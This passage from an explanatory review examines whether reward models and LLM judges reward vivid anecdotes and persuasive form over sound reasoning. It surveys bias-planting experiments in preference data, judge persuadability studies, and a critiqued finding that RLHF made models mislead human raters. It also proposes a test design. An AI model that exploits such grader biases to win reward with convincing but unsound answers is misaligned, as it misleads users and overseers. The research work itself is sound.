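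For each problem, a language model wrote several solutions and a reward model picked one. The researchers removed or changed part of the reward model's input and checked whether it still picked correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four sets of problems. The Skywork process model chose among 16 solutions by a strong mathematics model, while the Llama outcome model chose among 8 by a much weaker general-purpose model.

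| What the reward model saw | Skywork process model | Llama outcome model |
|---|---|---|
| No reward model used | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Reward models have some ability to spot wrong answers, since the Llama model raised the share of problems solved by more than 10 points. With the question hidden, the Llama model still kept about 70% of its benefit and the Skywork model about 80%. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether its reasoning is right for the question.

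This conclusion is too strong. Worked solutions usually repeat the numbers in the question, so a reader can often reconstruct the question from the solution. The Llama model also lost its entire benefit when solutions were paired with the wrong questions, which could not happen if it ignored the question.

The researchers also replaced the numbers in some questions with random ones, and this changed the rewards more than hiding the question did. They interpret this as a sign that the reward models rely on consistency. But a correct solution to the old question is usually wrong for the new one, so a perfect checker would change its score too.

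The study is less informative about bad steps, because the researchers removed steps but never inserted false ones. Reward models that detected the gaps might still miss a step that is fluent but wrong. Speed-limit answer C has no obvious gap, since it moves smoothly from dangerous drivers to a remedy for them. A reward model that mainly checks whether the parts of an answer fit together could score it almost as high as A.

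Hwang, Lee and colleagues found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) that persuasive wording can raise the scores LLM judges give to incorrect solutions, even in mathematics.

### Are models persuaded by the same arguments as people?

Open-ended arguments rarely have an answer key, so researchers often compare models' judgments with people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds.

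The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately on whether it had changed the poster's view.

The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because half of the replies had earned a delta, these figures mean the models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

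These low scores don't show that the models judge reasoning poorly. A delta records that one person changed their mind, possibly for a bad reason. A model that gave no credit to a moving but irrelevant story would be marked wrong if the story had persuaded the poster. People might also find it hard to predict what would persuade a stranger.

The types of appeal in each reply are more revealing. GPT-5.1 labeled the replies for appeals to reason, emotion and credibility. Credibility includes personal experience as well as professional expertise and authoritative sources. The table shows how often replies with certain combinations of appeals persuaded the original posters and, on average, the eight models.

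| Appeals in the reply | Share of replies | People persuaded | Models persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion only | 1.0% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Credibility only | 0.2% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Credibility and emotion | Under 1.5% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| Reason, credibility and emotion | 15.2% | 57.1% | 65.9% |

Purely emotional replies persuaded models much less often than they persuaded people. But the sample contains only about 60 of these replies, so chance could easily shift the rate for people by 12 points in either direction. Fewer than half of them had earned a delta from people, compared with half of all replies.

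Replies that combined an appeal to credibility with other appeals persuaded models more often than they persuaded people. The evidence is strongest for replies that used all three appeals, because there were about 900 of them.

An anecdote can appeal to emotion, credibility or both. "A speeding car killed my neighbor's son" appeals mainly to emotion, while "I have driven an ambulance for twenty years" appeals mainly to credibility. The results suggest that the second would influence a model more, but this is uncertain because the credibility category also includes citations of experts and official sources, which could account for the whole effect.

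*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) also found that models respond to signs of credibility. The study gave 18 small and medium-sized models false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, and worded each claim in 19 ways. Models were more likely than average to accept a claim attributed to an authority, and less likely to accept one presented as the belief of someone such as a brother. The claims were statements by users, not answers for a model to grade, but the results suggest that an invented expert could mislead a judge more than an invented neighbor would.

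LLM judges normally assess an argument from the outside instead of playing the person it is meant to persuade. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as observers, all eight accepted replies less often. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, when playing the poster, wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of all cases and wrongly rejected one in 8.0%. As an observer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 8.6% of cases and wrongly rejected one in 38.2%. The new instructions made this model accept far fewer replies but did not improve its ability to identify which ones had convinced people.

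Acceptance fell by 24 to 26 points for replies that appealed to reason and by 14 to 20 points for those that did not, so the drop was not specific to emotional replies.

### Staying on topic

Models also tended to accept replies that shared more of their vocabulary with the original post, while people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced something new. This could be a weakness in judging arguments, because a reply can stay on topic without supporting its conclusion.

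Older models showed a similar tendency. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models a controversial question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and two web passages that supported opposite answers. They recorded which passage the model's answer agreed with. Adding a line saying the passage was about the question made models agree with that passage substantially more often. Changes that might make a text more credible to people, such as adding scientific references, made little difference or reduced its influence.

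Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing each passage was from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which passages had affected the models' answers. Developers who ask an LLM judge to score passages may therefore get a different ranking than if they asked it to answer a question using the same passages.

A judge that treats a scene's relevance as a sign that it supports the argument could give equal credit to the scenes in speed-limit answers B and D, although only B's scene helps to explain a sound argument.

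### Legal content and rhetorical form

Deciding a legal case is closer to comparing two answers than to reading one reply, because the judge hears both sides. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote short arguments for each side. Models then decided the cases in 20 set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

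The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each would have won about half the time if only the facts and the law mattered.

A judge may be hard to persuade because it has a considered view or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. Two further tests help distinguish the two. In one, the researchers swapped the order of the two sides. In the other, they had a model decide a case without any arguments, then showed it only an argument for the opposite verdict. The table gives the results for four of the 20 set-ups.

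| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Verdict changes when sides swap places | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano (minimal reasoning) | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano probably couldn't tell which argument was better, since it reversed most of its verdicts when the sides swapped places and usually accepted a one-sided argument. It looks like the most independent judge only if we measure independence by how often the strongest advocate won. Claude and GPT-5.1 seem to have favored some answers regardless of who argued for them, but the choice of advocate still affected their decisions considerably.

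A judge that favors the stronger advocate may be responding to better legal points or to better writing. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had each of two advocates argue against itself, and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. If legal content matters to the judge, the summary should help, especially for a weak advocate that might have missed the best points.

The side with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of two advocates and four judges. Its win rate ranged from 51% to 68%, and the summary helped the weaker advocate, GPT-4o, more. Legal content therefore seems to matter, but most of the differences were small, and only one was statistically significant on its own.

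The researchers also compared countries, assuming that models know more American law than Irish law. A judge that responds to legal content should distinguish better between advocates when it knows the law. The choice of advocate usually made more difference in the American cases than in the Irish ones, but the variation between countries was significant in only 13 of 40 comparisons. Suttle and Lillis conclude that content contributes to persuasion, though they can't say how much compared with rhetorical form.

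Human experts did not provide a clear standard either. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and chose the argument they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, barely more than the 90 expected if they had chosen at random. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently rated GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate did. The models must have been responding to something that mattered less to the graduates.

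The number of separate points in an argument may be part of the explanation. All four Qwen set-ups favored the advocate who made more points, by up to 59% to 41%, while Gemini 3 Pro favored the one who made fewer. A judge like Qwen might prefer an answer that lists many considerations to one that develops a single example, and a judge like Gemini might do the opposite.

These cases were hard by design, so both sides usually had a defensible argument. The study therefore shows how models choose between such arguments, not whether they notice a broken one.

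### Judging research proposals

A research proposal is also an open-ended argument that a particular experiment would answer a particular question. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave language models pairs of AI safety research proposals and tested whether the models could tell which one experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The benchmark includes only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and came from researchers who felt strongly confident.

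That left 92 pairs. Other researchers scored the same proposal higher an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and almost all the models scored statistically close to chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result could be due to chance.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance as judges here, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

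Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. This resembles the weight models gave to relevance in the experiments with web passages.

The researchers who set the human standard agreed on only 53% of pairs when they worked alone. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements with a partner and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. Annotators who label preference data usually work alone, so a reward model trained on their judgments of equally difficult material would have little to learn from.

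*TASTE* measures which proposal researchers prefer overall, so a proposal could win because its topic is more important, not because its reasoning is better. *SoundnessBench* focuses more closely on reasoning. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in the paper that existing benchmarks rarely test whether language models can judge the methodological viability of a research idea. Their benchmark contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with the soundness scores reviewers gave those papers.

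### Checkable answers and unsupported conclusions

Judges work best when an answer can be checked. The mathematical reward models learned from solutions labeled with known outcomes, and they made language models noticeably more accurate. Arguments about speed limits rarely come with such labels, and even careful readers may disagree about which argument is better, so it is harder to train a judge and to tell how good it is.

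None of these studies gave a judge both a fallacious argument and a repaired version of it, so they do not directly estimate how often judges overlook fallacies or whether a story makes them overlook more. In the experiments with human readers, anecdotes made fallacies somewhat harder to identify, but the ChangeMyView results are a reason not to assume that models respond the same way.

A judge may also be able to recognize a fallacy but not look for one. A model could faithfully follow the judge prompt that Lambert reprints without checking whether the argument supports its conclusion, even if it could explain the flaw once someone pointed it out. Training judges to check the reasoning might help.

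A reward model that never learned to check whether conclusions follow would deduct little or nothing for the broken inference in speed-limit answer D. Even a small bonus for the scene could then put D ahead of A.

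## An experiment that would test the claim directly

Smith and Shaffer's second experiment varied vividness and argument quality independently, but it tested students. No published study appears to have done the same with reward models, although several come close.

### The closest existing tests

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that adds a surface feature to the worse of two answers. One feature is concreteness, defined as specific details such as numbers and technical terms. In the paper's example, a plain answer correctly says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while a more concrete one claims that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90". *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on seven of the benchmark's features. The models chose the better answer in 58% to 74% of pairs, but they may have made some of their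 errors even without the added features. The concreteness pairs are also an imperfect test of whether reward models favor vivid illustration over sound argument, because a wrong number is easier to check than an unsupported inference, and adding technical terms is different from telling a story.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) comes closer to testing reasoning. The researchers asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims and asked again. Some edits changed only the wording, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed whether the claim was justified, for example by extending a result from one basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that shouldn't have changed it, but changed it after only 31.9%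 of the edits that should have. This suggests that LLM judges may also miss hasty generalizations, which stretch a claim beyond its evidence in the same way. The study didn't test whether a story makes this harder to notice.

Two experiments with rewritten arguments also cover part of the design. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) made arguments more or less emotional while trying to preserve their meaning, and found no effect in more than half of cases. The later fallacy experiment by Chen and colleagues added anecdotes, but only to bad arguments.

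### Turning the four answers into a test item

The four speed-limit answers could form one item in a complete experiment. A and B are well reasoned, while B and D are illustrated. The decisive comparison is between A and D, because a reward model that favors illustration over good reasoning should score D higher.

The answers would need two changes before the experiment. B's scene has a girl chasing a ball and D's has a man speeding past a school. D could score well just because its scene is more dramatic, so both answers should use the same one. A also says that a slower car carries little more than a third of the energy, while C contains no comparable figure. A reward model might score A higher because of that figure rather than its better reasoning, so C needs a figure too.

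Experts in argument would then read the answers, without knowing which were meant to be flawed, and mark any step that fails. Researchers could keep an item only if at least 75% of the experts found the intended flaw in C and D and no serious flaw in A or B. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* used the same agreement threshold for its edits.

The reward model would score all four answers, and people would compare them in pairs. The human choices are necessary because a reward model that prefers D may have learned that preference from people or developed it independently. LLM judges should see each pair in both orders. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did this with 15,000 pairs of arguments and found that a small judge left pairs unresolved most often when comparing logic, and a larger one when comparing rhetoric.

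Testing every combination is practical. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) evaluated the same 166 answers under all 16 combinations of four settings, although the settings changed what the judge saw rather than the answers.

### Separating illustration from reasoning

The following formula describes the reward r:

r = a + b(illustrated) + c(well reasoned) + d(both) + e(log length).

The first three terms in brackets equal 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. The baseline, a, needs a separate value for each question, because rewards for answers to different questions aren't comparable. The last term accounts for remaining differences in length. Because it uses a logarithm, doubling an answer's length has the same effect whether the answer starts at 50 words or 200.

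The table shows what the formula gives when all four answers have the same length. The values a = 2, b = 1.5, c = 1 and d = −0.3 are invented, and the results omit the constant length term.

| Answer | Formula | Invented reward |
|---|---|---|
| C: badly reasoned, plain | a | 2.0 |
| A: well reasoned, plain | a + c | 3.0 |
| D: badly reasoned, illustrated | a + b | 3.5 |
| B: well reasoned, illustrated | a + b + c + d | 4.2 |

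This model rewards both qualities, but it scores D above A because b is greater than c. The gap of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% preference for the bad argument. A test that varied only the reasoning would miss the problem, because the model correctly scores A above C and B above D.

The ratio b/c compares how much a scene adds to the reward with how much good reasoning adds. Here it is 1.5. If c is positive, any ratio above 1 means that D scores higher than A. The ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards, so researchers can compare it across reward models, but it becomes unstable when c is close to zero. In that case, they should report b − c instead.

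The coefficient d shows whether the effect of a scene depends on the reasoning. If d is positive, a scene adds more to a good argument than to a bad one, as a useful explanation should. If d is negative, a scene weakens the model's preference for good reasoning. In the invented example, the model favors the better-reasoned answer by 1 point when both answers are plain, but by only 0.7 when both are illustrated.

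Smith and Shaffer's averages give rough values for human readers. With fitting images, b is 0.23, c is 2.08 and d is 0.51. With ill-fitting images, b is 0.41 and d is −0.89. The ratio b/c is therefore 0.11 with fitting images and 0.20 with ill-fitting ones, far below the value at which D would beat A. Annotators' values could differ because they compare two answers.

### How many pairs the experiment needs

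Suppose D really beats A 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the experiment needs

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780 pairs.

Detecting a true win rate of 60% would require about 190 pairs, while detecting one of 52.5% would require more than 3,100. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs for each feature, which is enough to detect a win rate of about 64% with the same reliability.

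The pairs must be independent, so the experiment needs about 780 different questions. Ten rewrites of each of 78 questions would also give 780 pairs, but results for the same question tend to be similar. If their correlation were 0.3, those pairs would be only as informative as about 210 independent ones. With equally noisy rewards, estimating d takes about twice as many questions as estimating an effect of the same size in b, because d is the difference between two differences.

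With a limited budget for human judgments, more questions are usually better than more raters per question. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.188 between people judging persuasiveness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If that figure represents the reliability of a single rater, averaging three raters would raise it to about 0.41, and reaching 0.8 would take 18. Researchers need that many only to identify which particular answers misled people, because an overall win rate can be precise even when individual judgments are noisy.

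### When rewriting changes the argument

A language model that adds a scene to C might also repair C's reasoning. *RewardExplainer* tells its editor to preserve an answer's reasoning, errors and length, but instructions may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues had models replace ordinary words with vivid ones, the models often disrupted the reasoning, so the team dropped this technique from the human study. Adding a separate sentence preserved the reasoning better. The scene should therefore have its own sentence, and the experts should check the answers again afterward.

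Rewriting can also improve the prose, which the RATE protocol partly corrects for. For some features, Liu and colleagues subtracted the effect of a matched control, a rewrite that doesn't target the feature. In this experiment, the control could add a dull sentence as long as the scene. Using several rewriting models, as Wang and colleagues did, would show whether the result depends on one model's style.

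Length matching can introduce its own bias. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that the RewardBench benchmark made its correct answers no longer than its incorrect ones, and that the shorter answer was then correct in 59.7% of pairs. Researchers should instead make the good argument longer as often as the bad one. They could also check whether a simple program that uses only surface features can identify the good arguments. If it can, a reward model could also identify them without assessing the reasoning.

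### When an example adds evidence

Because an anecdote can also be evidence, the experiment should test several kinds of added sentence, all of the same length.

| Added sentence | Speed-limit example | What a gain over the neutral sentence would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The council publishes its speed limits online | No gain, since this is the baseline |
| Irrelevant anecdote | A driver finds a lost dog on the way to work | A preference for stories as such |
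| Relevant imagined scene | A girl chases a ball into the road | A preference for vividness or for clearer explanation |
| Relevant true anecdote | A real town cut its limit and had fewer serious injuries | Possibly a justified reward for evidence |
| Relevant fabricated anecdote | The same story about an invented town | A reward for the appearance of evidence |

The decisive comparison should use the imagined scene rather than the true anecdote, as long as the scene makes no claim about how common such events are. The anecdote gives evidence that a lower limit reduced injuries, which supports D's conclusion, so adding it would partly repair the argument. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of covert language-model agents' persuasive tactics, uses a coding rule that could help. The rule distinguishes mentioning a personal experience from using one case as evidence of what usually happens.

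The irrelevant anecdote matters because any extra text might increase a judge's approval. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested this by adding explanations to incorrect answers. Judges who had first labeled an answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 36% to 39% of the time after seeing a plausible explanation, but 10% of the time after seeing one that offered no support. Relevant anecdotes may likewise have a larger effect than irrelevant ones, because they seem to support the conclusion.

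The fabricated anecdote tests whether a story's truth matters. It may not matter to a reward model like Skywork-Llama-8B that favors invented details. Human raters should be able to search for the town in the anecdote.

### When raters miss the flaw

A rater who prefers D to A may never have understood what was wrong with the reasoning, in which case the scene didn't cause the preference. Zhou and colleagues distinguish such errors from bias by looking at cases that the judge originally got right. This experiment can do the same by counting how many of the raters who prefer A to C then prefer D to A.

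Some raters will have chosen A over C by luck, and they might choose C next time even without a scene. Another group should therefore compare A with a version of C that has the neutral sentence instead of a scene. If 10% of that group switch to C, and 25% switch when C has a scene, only the extra 15 percentage points are due to the scene.

After choosing, raters should also try to identify the flaw. Many people find even simple fallacies difficult. Chen and colleagues' participants had completed higher education but averaged only 3.81 out of 5 on an introductory quiz. Asking about flaws before the comparison would prompt raters to check the reasoning more carefully than annotators normally do.

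### What would refute each view

The vividness view would fail if the imagined scene gave bad arguments no advantage with human raters. D would then beat C about half the time, and raters would prefer A to D as often as they prefer A to C. With 780 pairs, a win rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, which would rule out all but a small advantage for the scene.

The by-product view would be wrong if illustrated answers clearly won when length, formatting and tone were equal, for example if D beat C and B beat A 60% of the time.

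The evidence view would fail if irrelevant or fabricated anecdotes received as much reward as true ones. It would also fail if adding a scene raised the reward of a bad argument at least as much as that of a good one (b is positive and d is zero or negative).

People might prefer A while the reward model gives D the higher score. This would contradict the vividness view's explanation that reward models copy annotators' preferences, but training on that reward model would still favor the worse argument.

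## Does optimising the reward produce persuasive but unsound answers?

A reward model that scores speed-limit answer D above A can do harm only when somebody uses its scores to choose answers or train a language model. Researchers have shown that optimising the reward amplifies a preference for lists or bold text, and selecting replies for persuasiveness has made some models less accurate. The evidence for a similar effect with anecdotes is much weaker, and some findings count against it. In experiments with almost 77,000 people, models told to use stories were no more persuasive than models told simply to persuade.

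### How a small bonus spreads

Suppose that half of a language model's answers contain a scene, and that the reward model adds a small bonus, b, for it. Rewards also vary for other reasons, along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Let x be an answer's reward, measured from the midpoint between the average for answers with a scene and the average for answers without one. Then

P(answer has a scene, given its reward) = sigmoid(b × x).

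With a bonus of 0.5, an answer scoring at the midpoint has a 50% chance of containing a scene, and one scoring two points higher has a 73% chance. In best-of-n sampling, the winning score tends to rise with n, so scenes become more common among the winning answers.

| Answers generated (n) | Winners with a scene, bonus of 0.2 | Winners with a scene, bonus of 0.5 | Winners with a scene, if answers are otherwise equal |
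|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 55% | 63% | 94% |
| 16 | 59% | 71% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 62% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

In the last column, the answers are tied apart from the scene, so a plain answer wins only if none of the n answers has a scene. This happens with probability 0.5^n, whatever the size of the bonus. A small bias therefore matters most when the reward model can detect little other difference between the answers. For example, if every attempt at a hard question makes the same faulty inference, the scene may determine which attempt wins.

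Optimising the reward can add scenes without making the reasoning worse. If scenes and good reasoning occur independently, and the reward model gives some credit for both, best-of-n sampling makes both more common. Reasoning gets worse when there is a trade-off between the two, perhaps because the language model rarely produces both in one answer.

Suppose the reward model ranks B first, then D, then A, as in the invented example in the previous section. The language model writes A 50% of the time, D 49% and B only 1%. Best-of-4 sampling returns the unsound answer D 90% of the time, and best-of-16 returns it 85% of the time. Best-of-100 returns it only 37% of the time, because at least one of the 100 samples is usually B, which the reward model ranks above D. In this example, mild optimization makes the answers worse before much stronger optimization improves them. The outcome depends on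 how often the language model writes each answer as well as on the reward.

### Planting a preference for lists

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) traced a formatting bias from preference labels to a trained language model. They removed examples containing bold text or lists from a preference dataset. They then added a small number of pairs in which a formatted answer was preferred to the same answer without formatting, and trained reward models on the mixture.

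They measured the bias using 200 pairs of answers for each format, with the two answers in each pair differing only in formatting. The table shows how often the reward model preferred the formatted version.

| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% is at most about 500. About 100 pairs were therefore enough to turn no preference about lists into a clear preference for them.

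These pairs were unusually easy to learn from, however, because the formatted answer always won and differed from the losing answer only in its formatting. In real preference data, answers with anecdotes win only somewhat more often than they lose, and they differ from the competing answers in many other ways. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a preference from a few consistent examples, but a similar number of ordinary labels would probably have a smaller effect.

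The researchers used their reward models to train versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open language model. For direct preference optimization (DPO), the model generated five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a training pair. With all four reward models, the trained model used more bold text and more lists than before.

One of those four reward models was trained without any biased pairs. It showed almost no preference for lists when nothing else differed, yet training with it still made lists more common. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from the data isn't enough. Answers with lists may also have tended to have other qualities that the reward model scored highly. On the by-product view, anecdotes would spread in the same way, so a reward model could pass a carefully controlled test for anecdote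 bias and training with it could still make anecdotes more common.

The bias grew faster when the language model kept writing new answers during training. In ordinary DPO, the model writes all its answers before training begins, while in online DPO it writes a new batch after each round. A model that has begun to favor lists therefore gives the reward model more lists to choose from. After one round of 20,000 prompts, online DPO had produced about as much formatting bias as ordinary DPO did with 60,000, and further rounds increased the bias. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, also produced more bias than ordinary DPO. The paper reports that best-of-n sampling exploits the planted biases too.

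Because the researchers compared each model with its own starting point, they can attribute the change to preference training rather than to pretraining or the prompt. However, they measured formatting, not the quality of arguments. They suggest that format biases spread easily because a model can change format more easily than it can improve content. Scenes may spread for the same reason, since adding a child and a ball to an argument takes one sentence, while repairing answer C requires a different argument.

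### Convincing answers and a missing story

The best-known evidence that preference training makes wrong answers more convincing comes from Wen and colleagues, who trained language models on two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a long story, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. APPS is a set of programming problems. People recruited from universities and the freelancing site Upwork then judged outputs from before and after training.

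Wen and colleagues' main measure was the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct. For a fair comparison, they calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rate rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 on the programming task. Accuracy on the reading task stayed at roughly 50%, the score expected from guessing. They presented the result as an unintended effect of standard training practices.

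In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the practices were less standard than they had seemed, with two serious problems in the reading task.

1. *The language model saw only the start of each story.* The code cut stories off after 482 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most cases, the part that remained did not contain enough information to answer the question.
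2. *The reward model never saw the story at all.* It received the question, the two possible answers and the argument. It could reward an argument for sounding right, but it could not check a quotation or an event against the text.

This kind of training gives a model little reward for reading carefully. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question, and still wrote arguments for it.

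They then ran a corrected version in which both models received the full story. This required a newer language model that could read longer texts, and they also had it give its argument before its answer. The reward rose during training as before, but this time accuracy also rose, from 49% to 72%.

The missing text explains only part of the original result. In another run, the researchers kept the newer model and the new answer format but removed the story again. Accuracy was much lower than in the corrected version, but unlike with the original code, it did not fall while the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older model, the order of argument and answer, or both.

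Wen and colleagues replied that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because people with limited time can't check a long text either. Simulating that limit is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the language model. They defended that choice separately, noting that many developers shorten texts to save computing power.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the experiments, the reading task with a general-purpose reward model, and they did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and the reward depended on passing only the two easiest tests for each problem. These are reasons to doubt the size of the effect in that task, but Chandna and colleagues did not provide a corrected result.

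People did accept more wrong answers from these trained models, but there is no longer support for the claim that ordinary preference training has this effect when the reward model can see the relevant evidence.

For anecdotes, however, the reward model usually doesn't have the relevant evidence. Without a search engine, it can't check whether a town in an answer exists, just as it can't check a quotation from a story it wasn't given. The flawed experiment may therefore represent invented anecdotes better than it represents reading comprehension.

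### When the reward is persuasion itself

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the target is persuasion rather than preference. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

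The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. They used it as the reward model for best-of-n sampling. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Another language model with web search then rated the accuracy of the factual claims. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

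The table shows how the results changed when the reward model chose the replies. The open models were two sizes of Llama 3.1 with basic conversational training. The commercial models, such as GPT-4.5, had received their developers' full training.

| Models | Opinion change (points) | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | +2.32 | +1.15 | −2.22 |
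| Commercial models, second study | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | −1.20 (not significant) |
| Commercial models, third study | +0.80 | +0.32 (not significant) | −0.30 (not significant) |

Optimising for persuasion made the open models' replies more persuasive and less accurate, but the loss of accuracy was small, and it was not statistically detectable in the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues' statement that methods which increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy" is too broad for this method. They suggest that the commercial models' replies to the same message may have been too similar for selecting among them with the reward model to make much difference.

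The researchers also tested storytelling directly by randomly assigning each conversation one of eight prompts. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as possible, and the others each added a strategy. The storytelling prompt emphasized personal experiences and compelling narratives, while the information prompt emphasized facts and evidence. The table compares each strategy's average effect with that of the basic prompt.

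| Strategy | Difference in opinion change (points) |
|---|---|
| Information | +2.29 |
| Free choice among all the strategies | +1.37 |
| Techniques from parliamentary debates | +1.26 |
| Showing that others agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 |
| Appealing to the user's moral values | −0.78 |
| Drawing out the user's views first | −1.53 |

Storytelling made no difference on average. Its effect ranged from −0.80 to +0.75 points across four sets of conversations and was not statistically significant in any of them. A shortage of facts doesn't easily explain this. In the third study, models told to use stories made 6.9 factual claims per conversation, compared with 4.3 under the basic prompt. Across all the prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more opinion change, so the storytelling prompt should have changed opinions by about 0.8 points more than the basic prompt, but it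 changed them by 0.8 points less.

This is evidence against the vividness view, at least as an account of what changes political opinions. If stories don't persuade people, training a reward model on persuasion should not make it favor them. But participants knew they might be talking to a language model, which has no personal experiences, so they may have discounted its stories. They might also have enjoyed the stories without being persuaded, and a preference label would have recorded that enjoyment.

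Prompting reduced accuracy far more than the reward model did. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. Asking a model for more facts can thus make its arguments considerably less reliable, even without further training.

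The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Models that make many claims probably just get more of them wrong.

These results show that persuasive arguments can be unsound, because an argument with a false premise is unsound. They provide little evidence about the kind of failure in answers C and D, since nobody checked whether the models' conclusions followed from their claims. They also suggest that the usual warning sign is many statistics rather than a moving story. A reader who has learned to distrust anecdotes might be less wary of 20 confident claims in a row.

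Training may have had a larger effect in one comparison. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, and 12.5 percentage points fewer of its claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the developer's later training, since the two versions were probably the same size. That training may have included much besides preference optimization, so we can't tell from this comparison which part was responsible.

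### What released models write

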